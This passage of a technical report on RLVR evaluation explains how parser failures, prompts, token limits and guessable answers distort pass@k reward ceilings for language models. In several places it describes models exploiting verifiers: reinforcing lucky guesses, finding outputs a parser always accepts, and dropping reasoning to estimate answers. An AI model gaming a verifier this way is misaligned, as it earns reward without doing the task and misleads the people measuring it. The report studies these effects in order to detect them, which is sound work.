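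Another option is to find a near-optimal temperature without labeled validation data, using the method Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) present in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. They designed it for majority voting and for picking the best of several samples, so the temperature it selects may not be the best one for pass@256. Fixing the temperature in advance, for example at the training temperature, avoids the selection bias entirely.

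## How prompts, output formats and length limits change measured coverage

To grade a mathematics problem, a verifier first parses the model's text to find the final answer. If the parser finds nothing or picks out the wrong number, the output earns 0 even when the model has solved the problem. Such failures are common in base models and lower both p and the reward ceiling. RLVR usually removes them early in training, so reward can jump without the model exploiting the verifier or getting better at the task.

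### How a correct solution earns nothing

Many parsers read only answers inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B ends a solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A parser that looks only for a box counts this right answer as wrong.

A base model may also keep writing after its answer. If it invents and answers a new question, a parser that takes the last answer reads the wrong one. A missing or unfamiliar chat template (the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins) makes both problems more likely. The token limit can also cut off a sound solution before it reaches the answer.

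Suppose a model solves a prompt in 2% of its samples, but the parser can extract an answer from only 10% of samples, whether or not they are correct. The measured success rate is then 0.2%, and measured pass@256 drops from 0.99 to 0.40.

| True success rate | pass@256, every sample readable | pass@256, one in ten readable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

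For hard prompts, measured pass@k falls about as much as it would if k were divided by ten. For easy prompts, pass@256 doesn't fall, although the measured mean reward before training is ten times too low.

Repairing the format multiplies p by ten here, which is too little to lift reward far above the ceiling at k = 256. Formatting alone can do that only if readable samples are about as rare as one in k. But if training also makes correct solutions 50 times as likely, the total amplification M is 500, and by the bound given earlier, reward can reach 2.5 times the ceiling at k = 256. With good formatting from the start, M would be 50 and reward could exceed the ceiling by less than 1%.

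### How quickly training repairs the format

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tracks the repair in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model was trained on a single problem, so it had little new mathematics to learn from. The table gives results on the 500 problems of MATH500. For the last column, a second language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether each output contained the correct answer, boxed or not.

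| Training step | Outputs with a boxed answer | Accuracy, parser | Accuracy, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

Accuracy nearly doubled in 60 steps. If accuracy among the boxed answers had stayed at its initial 60%, the increase in boxing alone would have raised total accuracy to 59%, accounting for about two thirds of the gain.

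The two accuracy columns agree closely, so the unboxed outputs at step 0 rarely contained a correct answer in another form. About 40% of the model's outputs on this benchmark ended in repeated text, and many of those probably never reached an answer. A more lenient parser would therefore have raised this model's ceiling very little.

### When the parser is the problem

Other base models state their answers, but in a place where the parser doesn't look. Lyu compared three base models of about 7 billion parameters with four RLVR-trained versions of them on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. Parsers copied from public code showed a clear gain from training in some of the comparisons, averaging 22.5 points. On the same outputs, a parser that reads both boxed and unboxed answers showed a gain of 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from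 a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models, rather than a parser, read a sample of the responses. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowered the 82% to 75%.

The result varies by model and task. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with DAPO, the format share was about 2%. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the outputs with a readable answer had a box both before and after training, so a box-only parser missed few of these answers. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%.

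On one set of 500 science questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points with a parser that reads only boxed answers, 1.0 with one that also reads letters in the text, and −1.8 with one that looks for a line beginning "Answer:".

A lenient parser counts some wrong answers as correct. In a small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most lenient of three parsers accepted any output that contained the correct number. It found 96% of the correct answers, but only 70% of the outputs it accepted were correct. A parser that required answer tags found only 31% of the correct answers, but 96% of the outputs it accepted were correct. At large k, the lenient parser's false positives accumulate and make the ceiling too high.

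The same experiment used each parser as the reward in a separate training run on 100 problems. On 50 test questions, the model trained with the lenient parser scored 46%, the same as before training. The model trained with the tag parser scored 48%, and the one trained with a parser that takes the last number in the text scored 32%, even though that parser had been the most accurate of the three for measurement. With one run per parser and so few questions, the ranking could easily be due to chance, and it changed when the models sampled their answers instead of always taking the most likely token.

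The run that used the tag parser shows more clearly how formatting affects the reward. Accuracy measured by that parser rose from 10% to 27%, while the share of tagged outputs rose from 42% to 89%. If accuracy among tagged outputs had stayed constant, the increase in tagging alone would have raised measured accuracy to about 21%.

### How much evaluation settings matter

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. They changed one setting at a time and measured pass@1.

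| Setting | What they varied | Effect on pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 seeds | Up to 15 points |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | Up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Two packages, two models | 0 and 4.5 points |

Most of the seed variation comes from the small size of the benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Estimating the ceiling from a thousand prompts, with hundreds of samples each, averages out this noise. Some of the hardware effect is probably noise too, because with ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 4 points between the best and worst of five clusters.

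Prompts and token limits still affect measured coverage when samples are larger. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared a mathematics prompt inside the model's chat template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruction-tuned models did consistently worse without the template. Some purely pre-trained models do better without it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the mathematics model's apparent gain from RLVR came from adapting to that template, and its score after training was close to the base model's score without the template.

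### The disputed baselines

In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that such effects had distorted several well-known results. They took the scores that seven RL papers reported for their models before training and compared them with Qwen's official figures or with the standardized results of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the reported scores were too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the corrected starting score. Chandak and colleagues suspected that answer formats, parsing, temperature and token limits caused the discrepancies.

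One of the seven was the one-example paper, which reports a starting score of 36.0% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7%. Another was *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little to do with correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with the true reward, 21.4 with random rewards and 13.8 with a reward for including a boxed answer. Graphcore's summary of the paper notes that the model's starting score was 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the standardized evaluation, and that correcting the baseline does not explain all of the gain. Adding the reported gains to 49.4% gives 78.5% for the true reward and 70.8% for random rewards, both above the corrected baseline, and 63.2% for the box reward, which is below it.

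A reader of the essay objected that the better evaluation might add the same 15 points to every model, trained or not, which would leave the gains intact. The reader also noted that Qwen's report gives only 55.4% for the 7B model with four worked examples. The reply was that this figure covers the full MATH test set, not the 500-problem subset, and that nobody could re-test the trained models because they had not been released. The papers' gains are therefore uncertain, but the comparison cannot show that they are false, which is a narrower conclusion than the essay's summary suggests.

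Hochlehnert and colleagues ran some base and trained models through the same evaluation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH500, and three RLVR-trained versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. The gains were 12 to 15 points, about half of what Shao and colleagues reported from their lower baseline.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as the disputed paper, reports that the disputed paper's results hold across several prompts. It also describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. These figures are for pass@1. The effect on pass@256 should be smaller on easy problems, which a base model solves many times in 256 samples even with poor formatting.

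### Prompts with and without worked examples

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt has none. Yue and colleagues gave their base models the zero-shot prompt from RLVR training because examples might change how a model reasons as well as how it formats its answer. Without the examples, the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text. With enough samples they still solved hard problems in the right format, but the worked example above suggests that the measured pass@256 was too low on problems with few readable solutions.

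Few-shot prompts do not reliably fix this. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* compares several prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all at pass@1.

| Prompt or training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.0% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen's four official examples | 59.2% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.7% |
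| One problem with the model's own solution | 75.4% | 15.8% | 48.4% | 37.4% |
| RLVR on that one problem, no examples | 79.2% | 23.8% | 60.3% | 40.2% |

The official examples raised scores on MATH500 but lowered them on both competition sets, so a ceiling measured with them could be lower than the zero-shot ceiling. A single example in the model's own style brought the average score to within three points of the trained model's. This suggests that self-written solutions make better examples than standard ones, though the evidence comes from one problem and two models of the same family.

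A team can also split the k samples among several wordings of the instructions. This protects against one unlucky wording, with the same trade-offs as splitting them among temperatures. A team that instead picks the best single wording should again do so on separate samples. The main ceiling should use the zero-shot training prompt because the run samples with that prompt. A second measurement with a self-written example or other wordings is most useful on prompts where the first ceiling is near zero.

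### When a prompt gives too much help

Pass@k still measures the base model if an added instruction or example only tells the model how to present its work, but not if it supplies part of the solution. Suppose a problem needs an unusual substitution that the model tries once in 1,000 samples, and half of those attempts succeed. Then p is 0.0005 and pass@256 is 0.12. A hint that names the substitution raises p to 0.5 and pass@256 to almost 1, but the training prompts don't include the hint, so the model still has to come up with the substitution unaided.

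One safeguard is to add the same text to every prompt and to write it without looking at the solutions. Any worked examples should not closely resemble training problems. A team can also compare accuracy among readable answers with and without the added text. If the text makes more answers readable and this accuracy stays about the same, formatting explains most of the change in coverage. If this accuracy rises sharply, the text is probably helping the model solve the problems.

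When training prompts include hints, such as the partial solutions in *QuestA*, the ceiling should be measured on the same hinted prompts.

### Token limits

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tight token limits substantially lowered the scores of three reasoning models. Longer responses were more often incorrect even when the model completed them, so with more tokens the unfinished outputs might not have succeeded as often as the finished ones.

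A better method is to save the unfinished samples and let the model continue them under a higher length limit. The same samples then give the ceiling at both limits, and only the unfinished ones need more computation.

The main ceiling should be estimated with the token limit used in training, since a solution that exceeds it earns no reward. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens in their evaluations but 8,192 in their training runs, and the longer limit can only raise the ceiling. If a run increases its limit in stages, the estimate should use the final limit. Even with matching limits, the estimate can still be too low, because training may teach the model to write shorter solutions that fit.

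### Settings that must match

Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, recommend giving base and trained models the same sampling budget, prompts and verifier. Mismatches do not always favor the trained model. One RLVR-trained model they re-tested scored 85.7% on AMC 2023, compared with the 79.3% in its own paper. For a reward ceiling, these settings have to match the training run:

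| Setting | What to check |
|---|---|
| Template | The chat markers, instructions and default system message. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the default message itself asks for a boxed answer. |
| Parser | The same code and version, including any fallback rule for outputs without a box. |
| Token limit | The maximum length, and the rule that ends an output. |
| Tools | The same tools, call format, time limits and error messages. |
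| Turns | The same maximum number, and the same treatment of invalid actions. |
| Numerical setup | The precision of the model's weights, the inference software and, where possible, the hardware. |

Format errors compound in multi-turn tool use. In *FrameThinker* (2025), a system that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns, one invalid action ends the rollout with no reward. If a base model formats each action correctly 90% of the time, only about 35% of its ten-action rollouts will contain no invalid action. Measuring the ceiling with a more forgiving tool interface than the one used in training would miss these failures.

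The numerical setup usually matters less. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that batch size and the number and type of processors can change a model's outputs, because small rounding differences early in a text grow as the model continues. When outputs are sampled randomly, much of this variation acts as extra noise.

### A format-only baseline

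Even when the settings match, the base model's formatting failures still lower the estimated ceiling. To see how much they matter, a team can train a copy of the base model on the same prompts with a reward of 1 whenever the parser finds an answer, right or wrong. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses a slightly stricter reward that also requires the answer to be a valid mathematical expression.

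The one-example paper ran this comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 1,200 problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share of gain from format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| Minerva | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |

The format reward accounts for most of the gain on MATH500 but little of the gain on the harder AIME problems. A team would therefore need to make this comparison on its own training prompts, preferably grouped by difficulty.

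Some of what a format-only run gains may not come from formatting. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards helped more than the format reward did. *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations for the effect of random rewards, including memorized test problems, and describes the question as open. Formatting is still a plausible part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that on a benchmark free of leaked problems, accuracy improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

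A format-only run can also damage the model. In the small GSM8K experiment, 100 steps of format-only training raised the share of tagged answers from 44% to 100% but cut accuracy from 23% to 2.5%. *FrameThinker* dropped its format reward because the model learned to answer immediately, sometimes with a random guess, to avoid the risk of an invalid action. The run should therefore stop when the share of readable answers levels off, and the team should check that accuracy among those answers has not fallen.

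The resulting checkpoint's pass@k, measured the same way as the base model's, gives a second ceiling. If training reward crosses the first ceiling but stays below the second, formatting is the likely explanation. Before starting the extra run, a team can rescore its stored base-model samples with a second parser, as Lyu recommends. Rescoring takes almost no compute and finds answers written in the wrong place, but it cannot recover answers that the model never reached.

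## How guessable answers inflate pass@k

Guessable answers make the estimated ceiling too high, the opposite of the effect of formatting failures. Verifiers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions usually check only the final answer, so an output with a faulty argument, or none, earns the full reward if its answer happens to be right.

### The guessing floor

Suppose a question has S plausible answers, and a model that can't solve it picks each of them equally often. Its guess rate, the probability that an output produced without solving the problem is still correct, is 1/S. All k guesses miss with probability (1 − 1/S)^k, so the model's pass@k is

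guessing floor = 1 − (1 − 1/S)^k.

| Type of answer | S | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Integer from −100 to 100 | 201 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
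| AIME answer, 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The floor is about 0.63 when k equals S and 0.95 when k is three times S. Keeping it below 0.05 at k = 256 takes about 5,000 equally likely answers. A smaller k would also lower the floor, but k should not be below the number of rollouts per prompt in the RL run.

Guess rates that hardly affect an ordinary benchmark can greatly inflate a pass@k ceiling. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scoring guide that rates guessing as a minimal problem if it would succeed less than about 10% of the time. This threshold is sensible for a test that allows one attempt, but with 256 attempts, a guess rate of 1% gives a pass@k of 0.92.

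### Why this loosens the ceiling

A model that guesses evenly on a four-option question it cannot solve gets an average reward of 0.25, but its pass@16 is 0.99. Training can then raise the reward from 0.25 to nearly 1 without exceeding the ceiling. The model might have learned to solve the question, memorized the stored letter, or found an output that the parser always accepts, and comparing the reward with the ceiling doesn't show which. Comparing them prompt by prompt doesn't help either, because at large k a question with few plausible answers rarely has a ceiling near zero.

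Memorizing is easy because lucky guesses earn reward. If a run draws eight rollouts for a four-option question, at least one guess is right 90% of the time, and the training algorithm makes that answer more likely. GRPO can reinforce a lucky guess strongly because it gives a success more weight the rarer it is within its group, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. In a group of 16 rollouts, a lone success gets about 3.9 times the weight of a success in a group where half the rollouts are correct. This is useful if the lone success comes from good reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same weight. When a model guesses evenly among the integers from −10 to 10, about 37% of its groups of 16 contain exactly one lucky answer.

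Several teams avoid multiple-choice questions for this reason. *FEVO* (2025), which trains models for financial reasoning, calls guessing a reward-hacking risk and rewrites multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones before reinforcement learning. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k comparison, and Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice items from their visual benchmarks.

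### Reasoning and guessing in one formula

Wang and colleagues split the success probability of a single sample into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r)p_g.

Here p_r is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer by reasoning, and p_g is the guess rate, the probability that it gets the answer some other way when reasoning fails. Rearranging gives 1 − p = (1 − p_r)(1 − p_g), which means that a sample fails only if both routes fail. For k independent samples,

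pass@k = 1 − (1 − p_r)^k (1 − p_g)^k.

Guessing therefore matters most on prompts the model can barely solve. With p_r = 0.01, reasoning alone gives a pass@256 of 0.92, and guessing evenly among 1,000 answers raises it only to 0.94. The same guessing raises pass@256 from 0.23 to 0.40 when p_r = 0.001, and from 0 to 0.23 when p_r = 0. With only 21 possible answers, pass@256 rounds to 1.00 in all three cases.

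Wang and colleagues use the same split to estimate how many of a small model's correct answers are guesses. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct before training, the estimate is 53% on AQuA, which has five options per question. It is 30% on the mathematics part of MMLU and 23% on SAT-Math, which both have four. The researchers assume that the model guesses evenly among the options whenever its reasoning fails.

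The two parts are not always clearly distinct. A model that rules out two of four options and picks between the others has a guess rate of 0.5, although it partly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues also apply the formula to search agents, which look up information over several turns. For these agents, p_g includes correct answers reached through redundant or invalid searches, although such answers are not guesses in the usual sense.

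### Guessable answers in an open-ended training set

Removing multiple-choice questions does not eliminate lucky guesses, because many open-ended mathematics questions have few possible answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the MATH training problems by the form of the stored answer. Of the 7,399 problems with an answer they could extract, 56% had one of the five forms they call bounded. They assigned each form a guess rate based on the number of possible answers. The last two columns of the table show the guessing floor at those rates.

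| Form of answer | Share of problems | Guess rate | Guessing floor at k = 256 | Added coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.76% | 1.00 | 24.4 points |
| Other integer from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.50% | 0.72 | 16.6 points |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.00% | 0.92 | 6.9 points |
| Item from a listed set | 0.6% | 20.00% | 1.00 | 0.6 points |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 0.99% | 0.92 | 0.4 points |
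| Everything else | 44.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All problems | 100% | | | 48.9 points |

A program that only picks random answers of the right form would therefore cover about 49% of this training set at k = 256, with a mean reward of about 1.5%. It would cover 17% at k = 16, and nearly all of the bounded problems, or 56% of the set, at k = 1,024.

The calculation assumes that the guesser knows the form of each answer, chooses evenly among all answers of that form, and never correctly guesses an answer of any other form. It also depends on Wang and colleagues' counts, which include about 100 simple fractions. Their definition (numerator and denominator of at most 20 in absolute value, in lowest terms) allows 470, excluding integers. Using 470 lowers the total from 49% to 45%.

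These assumptions make the estimate too high when the model doesn't know the form of the answer in advance. But the wording of a question often narrows the possibilities much further than the form does, which makes the estimate too low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the kinds of questions that Beam's developers removed from their reinforcement learning data because the answers were too easy to guess. These include yes/no and multiple-choice questions, questions whose wording supplies a short list of candidates, and questions about quantities with few possible values, such as the rank of a matrix. The developers also removed questions whose answers are unusually common across the collection, such as 0, 1 and π.

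Common answers matter in MATH too. Wang and colleagues report that a program that answers "2" to every problem scores 2.69%. They also report 20.6% for the ten most common answers, which they describe as the accuracy of sampling evenly from those ten. But a program that ignores the question and gives one answer can't score more than 2.69%, because "2" is the most common answer. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, which a program could get right by trying all ten on every problem. Picking one of the ten at random would score about 2.1%.

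The same applies to their figure of about 50% for the 100 most common answers. A program that tries those 100 answers on every problem, without reading the problem, covers about half of the training set. Drawing 256 times at random from the list would cover about 46%, close to the estimate based on the form of the answer.

The share of MATH problems with bounded answers falls from 69% at the lowest of five difficulty levels to 46% at the highest. Wang and colleagues emphasize the easy problems, where a model early in training gets most of its rewards. For estimating a ceiling, the 46% among the hardest problems matters more, because guessing adds little coverage on problems that the model can already solve.

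### How models actually guess

The formula gives a true lower limit only for a model that guesses evenly. A model that gives the same answer every time to a question it can't solve gains nothing from more samples. If it chooses one of four options this way and is right on a quarter of the questions, its pass@k is 0.25 for every k. Since pass@k is a concave function of p, uneven guess rates give a lower pass@k than even ones with the same average.

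Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Before training, the models' pass@32 ranged from 50% to 78%. If the prompts included the options, uniform random guessing would have given 99.99%, so the models must have repeated the same wrong choices or often failed to give a readable answer. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which makes repetition more likely. Le and colleagues kept k at 32 or below because larger values reward repeated guessing, but 32 is already far too large when a model guesses uniformly among four options.

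Guesses can also be worse than random. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that some models scored below chance on multiple-choice questions because features of the options steered them toward wrong answers. The guess rate on such questions can be close to zero, so a ceiling based on 1/S would overstate the effect of guessing. A team therefore needs to measure the guess rate rather than assume it is 1/S.

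With enough samples, though, guessing can still bring coverage to its maximum when there are few possible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) show this in *Beyond Pass@k* with a test set of generated probability problems that has only 30 different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples per problem. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would have reached 0.9998 with 256 samples, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can solve the problems. On a harder version of the test, the model also had high coverage at large k, but its coverage fell sharply when the researchers counted only problems it solved in at least 2.5% of samples.

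Hand checks of reasoning suggest that guessing inflates pass@k less on problems with many possible answers. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful outputs on problems it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case. In 1,024 tries, a model guessing uniformly from 0 to 999 would hit the right answer on almost two thirds of the AIME problems it couldn't solve, but at most two of the AIME problems checked were lucky hits. AIME answers may therefore be harder to guess in practice than the uniform-guessing estimate suggests, although the sample is tiny.

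Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 200 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be difficult for the strongest models. Coverage rose from 1.1% at k = 1 to 36.5% at k = 256. A model of this size seems unlikely to solve more than a third of these questions by reasoning, so many of the successes are probably guesses, though coverage alone can't show how many.

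### Counting activities and scheduling them

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) shows how much the ceiling depends on what the verifier checks. In the paper's Activity Scheduling task, the model sees a table of 5 to 16 activities with start and end times and has to choose the largest set that does not overlap. The model reports the number of activities chosen and lists their IDs in order of end time. Alam and Rastogi generated the tables so that each has exactly one best schedule, so a program can check both parts of the answer.

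The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 20 passes over the training tables, with eight rollouts per table in each pass. The reward depended only on the number of activities. The study then drew 256 samples for each of 462 test tables, whose lengths did not appear in training, and measured both pass@256 and how often the most common of the 256 answers was correct.

| Measure on the test tables | Before training | After training |
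|---|---|---|
| Number of activities, pass@256 | about 1.0 | slightly lower |
| Number of activities, most common answer | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Exact schedule, pass@256 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Exact schedule, most common answer | 0.004 | 0.34 |

Before training, the model found the right number for almost every table within 256 tries, but the right schedule for only 14% of them. With at most 16 possible numbers, even guessing would give a pass@256 of 1.00. No reward can exceed a ceiling based on the number, so that ceiling is useless. A ceiling based on the schedule is low enough that a suspicious rise in reward could exceed it.

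The stricter ceiling may be somewhat too low. The verifier accepts only IDs listed in the right order, so it rejects a correct set in the wrong order. Training also improved the model's schedules, even though the reward didn't depend on them. The trained model's most common schedule was correct on 34% of the tables, a larger share than the original model solved in 256 tries. A run judged by exact schedules could therefore exceed its ceiling through real improvement.

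In a second experiment, Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact schedule instead. They report that the most common schedule was then correct on 72% of the tables, but elsewhere they give a pass@256 of about 0.60 for the same models. The two figures can't both be right, because whenever the most common schedule is correct, at least one of the 256 samples is too.

Results were less encouraging on their other task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of 5 to 16 numbers. This means picking as many numbers as possible, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before. When the reward depended only on the subsequence's length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and just gave an answer. Its most common answer for the length was correct more often than before training, but it remained poor at finding the subsequence itself. A small bonus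 for correct formatting kept the responses long but didn't fix this. Nearly all of those responses contained Python code, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer.

Alam and Rastogi suspected that the model had learned to estimate the length from simple features of the list. They trained a separate statistical model to predict its answers from features such as how often the numbers rise and the results of some quick approximate methods. These features explained none of the variation in the model's answers before training and 74% after. This is only limited evidence of estimation, because the same features would also do well at predicting the answers of a model that solved every problem correctly. The model's continued failure to find the subsequence is stronger evidence.

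Here, training seems to have improved the model's guesses without teaching it the task. A ceiling based on the length could not show this, because guessing alone again gives a pass@256 of 1.00. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact subsequence instead, the share of lists on which the most common answer was fully correct rose from about 8% to 42%.

### Why code is harder to guess

Guessing succeeds much less often when a verifier requires several correct answers, because the guess rates multiply. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calculates that random guessing gets five four-option questions all correct about once in 1,000 tries. If a verifier rewarded only five correct answers out of five, the guessing floor at k = 256 would fall from 1.00 to 0.22.

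Unit tests have a similar effect, since a program has to produce the right output for every test. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing, and treat pass@k as more reliable for code than for mathematics. If each of ten tests expects an integer from −10 to 10, a program that prints random integers in that range passes them all about once in 17 trillion tries.

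Tests protect less against guessing when there are few of them and the expected outputs are simple. A program that prints a random "yes" or "no" passes all ten tests once in 1,024 tries on average, which gives a pass@256 of 0.22. If all ten tests expect "no", a program that always prints "no" passes every time. A team should therefore check how many tests a coding prompt has and how much their expected outputs vary before treating the prompt as safe from guessing.

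## Removing guesses and grader errors from the ceiling

Lucky guesses and wrong outputs that the verifier accepts both raise the estimated ceiling, because each adds one to c, the number of accepted samples. The easiest corrections are to drop prompts or lower k. Checking the accepted samples a second time is more reliable but takes more work.

### Dropping questions and lowering k

Leaving out multiple-choice questions takes no extra sampling. Yue and colleagues did this for their visual tests, as did Chen and colleagues for INFUSER. Including such questions can change how a result is interpreted. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision model trained by reinforcement learning with its starting model on a subset of MathVision, a benchmark that includes multiple-choice questions. The trained model was ahead only up to k = 4. Guessing alone could produce a crossover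 that early when questions list answer options.

A team that drops these questions has no ceiling for them, so it also has to leave them out of the training reward before comparing that reward with the ceiling. Many guessable questions also remain. On MATH, random answers of the right form would still cover about 49% of the problems at k = 256.

Yue and colleagues used a second filter on AIME 2024. They sampled several answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-7B without a chain of thought, and removed a problem as guessable if the model was right at least once but less than about 5% of the time. They kept problems that the model often answered correctly, reasoning that these were probably easy. The filter cut the set from 30 problems to 18. It is rough, because it also removes problems that the model can sometimes work out without writing anything down. The result also depends on how many answers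 are sampled, because even a uniform guesser would hit most AIME answers with enough tries.

Lowering k to about 32, the limit that Le and colleagues used, also takes no extra work. With the guess rates that Wang and colleagues assigned to MATH answers, this reduces the share of problems covered by random guessing from 49% to about 25%. But the lower k also excludes some real solutions. A prompt that the model solves by sound reasoning once in 100 tries has a pass@256 of 0.92 and a pass@32 of only 0.28. If the run draws 200 or more rollouts per prompt, the model could easily learn to solve that prompt and exceed the ceiling through sound reasoning.

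### Asking for a richer answer

A longer answer is harder to guess. In the Activity Scheduling task, asking for the schedule instead of the number of activities lowered the base model's pass@256 from about 1.0 to 0.14. Many mathematics problems allow a similar change. For example, if the answer is the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, the verifier could require N as well.

Someone has to write the new reference answers, and a correct solution can fail in more ways under the stricter format. Training also has to reward the richer answer. If it rewards only the short one, the model gets no reward for getting the rest right, and its reward still includes guesses that the ceiling excludes.

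*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* describes a way to make multiple-choice questions harder to guess without writing new answers. It pools the options of several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one shuffled list. The model then assigns an option to each question and can use each option only once. With N questions and M options, a random assignment is completely correct with probability

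(M − N)! / M!.

The chance of guessing all five four-option questions correctly is about one in 1.9 million when the model answers them as a group, compared with one in 1,024 when it answers them separately. At k = 256, the pass@k expected for the whole group if the model only guesses falls from 0.22 to about 0.0001.

These figures apply only if the verifier rewards only fully correct groups. Grading each question separately would leave a guess rate of one in 20, and pass@256 would still round to 1.00. The calculation also assumes random guessing across all the options in the group. A model that can match every option to its question has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing the whole group correctly.

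Pooling makes the task harder in other ways. On the reading test QuALITY, Qwen3-32B got 35% of three-question groups completely right but only 9% of six-question groups, although its accuracy on individual questions fell only from 70% to 64%. An option written for one question may also correctly answer another, so the researchers used three models to screen for such cases. Like other formats that require a richer answer, pooling helps only if training uses the same prompts.

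### Correcting for chance

The guess rate p_g also allows a correction with no change to the prompts. Solving the formula p = p_r + (1 − p_r)p_g for p_r, the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, gives

p_r = (p − p_g) / (1 − p_g).

The corrected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p_r)^k. If the verifier accepts 30% of a model's answers to a four-option question and the guess rate is 0.25, p_r is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067.

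| k | Uncorrected pass@k | Corrected pass@k | Highest honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column accounts for the trained model's guesses. When the model fails to solve a question, its one answer is still right a quarter of the time, so the reward can legitimately reach the corrected pass@k plus a quarter of the difference between that and 1.

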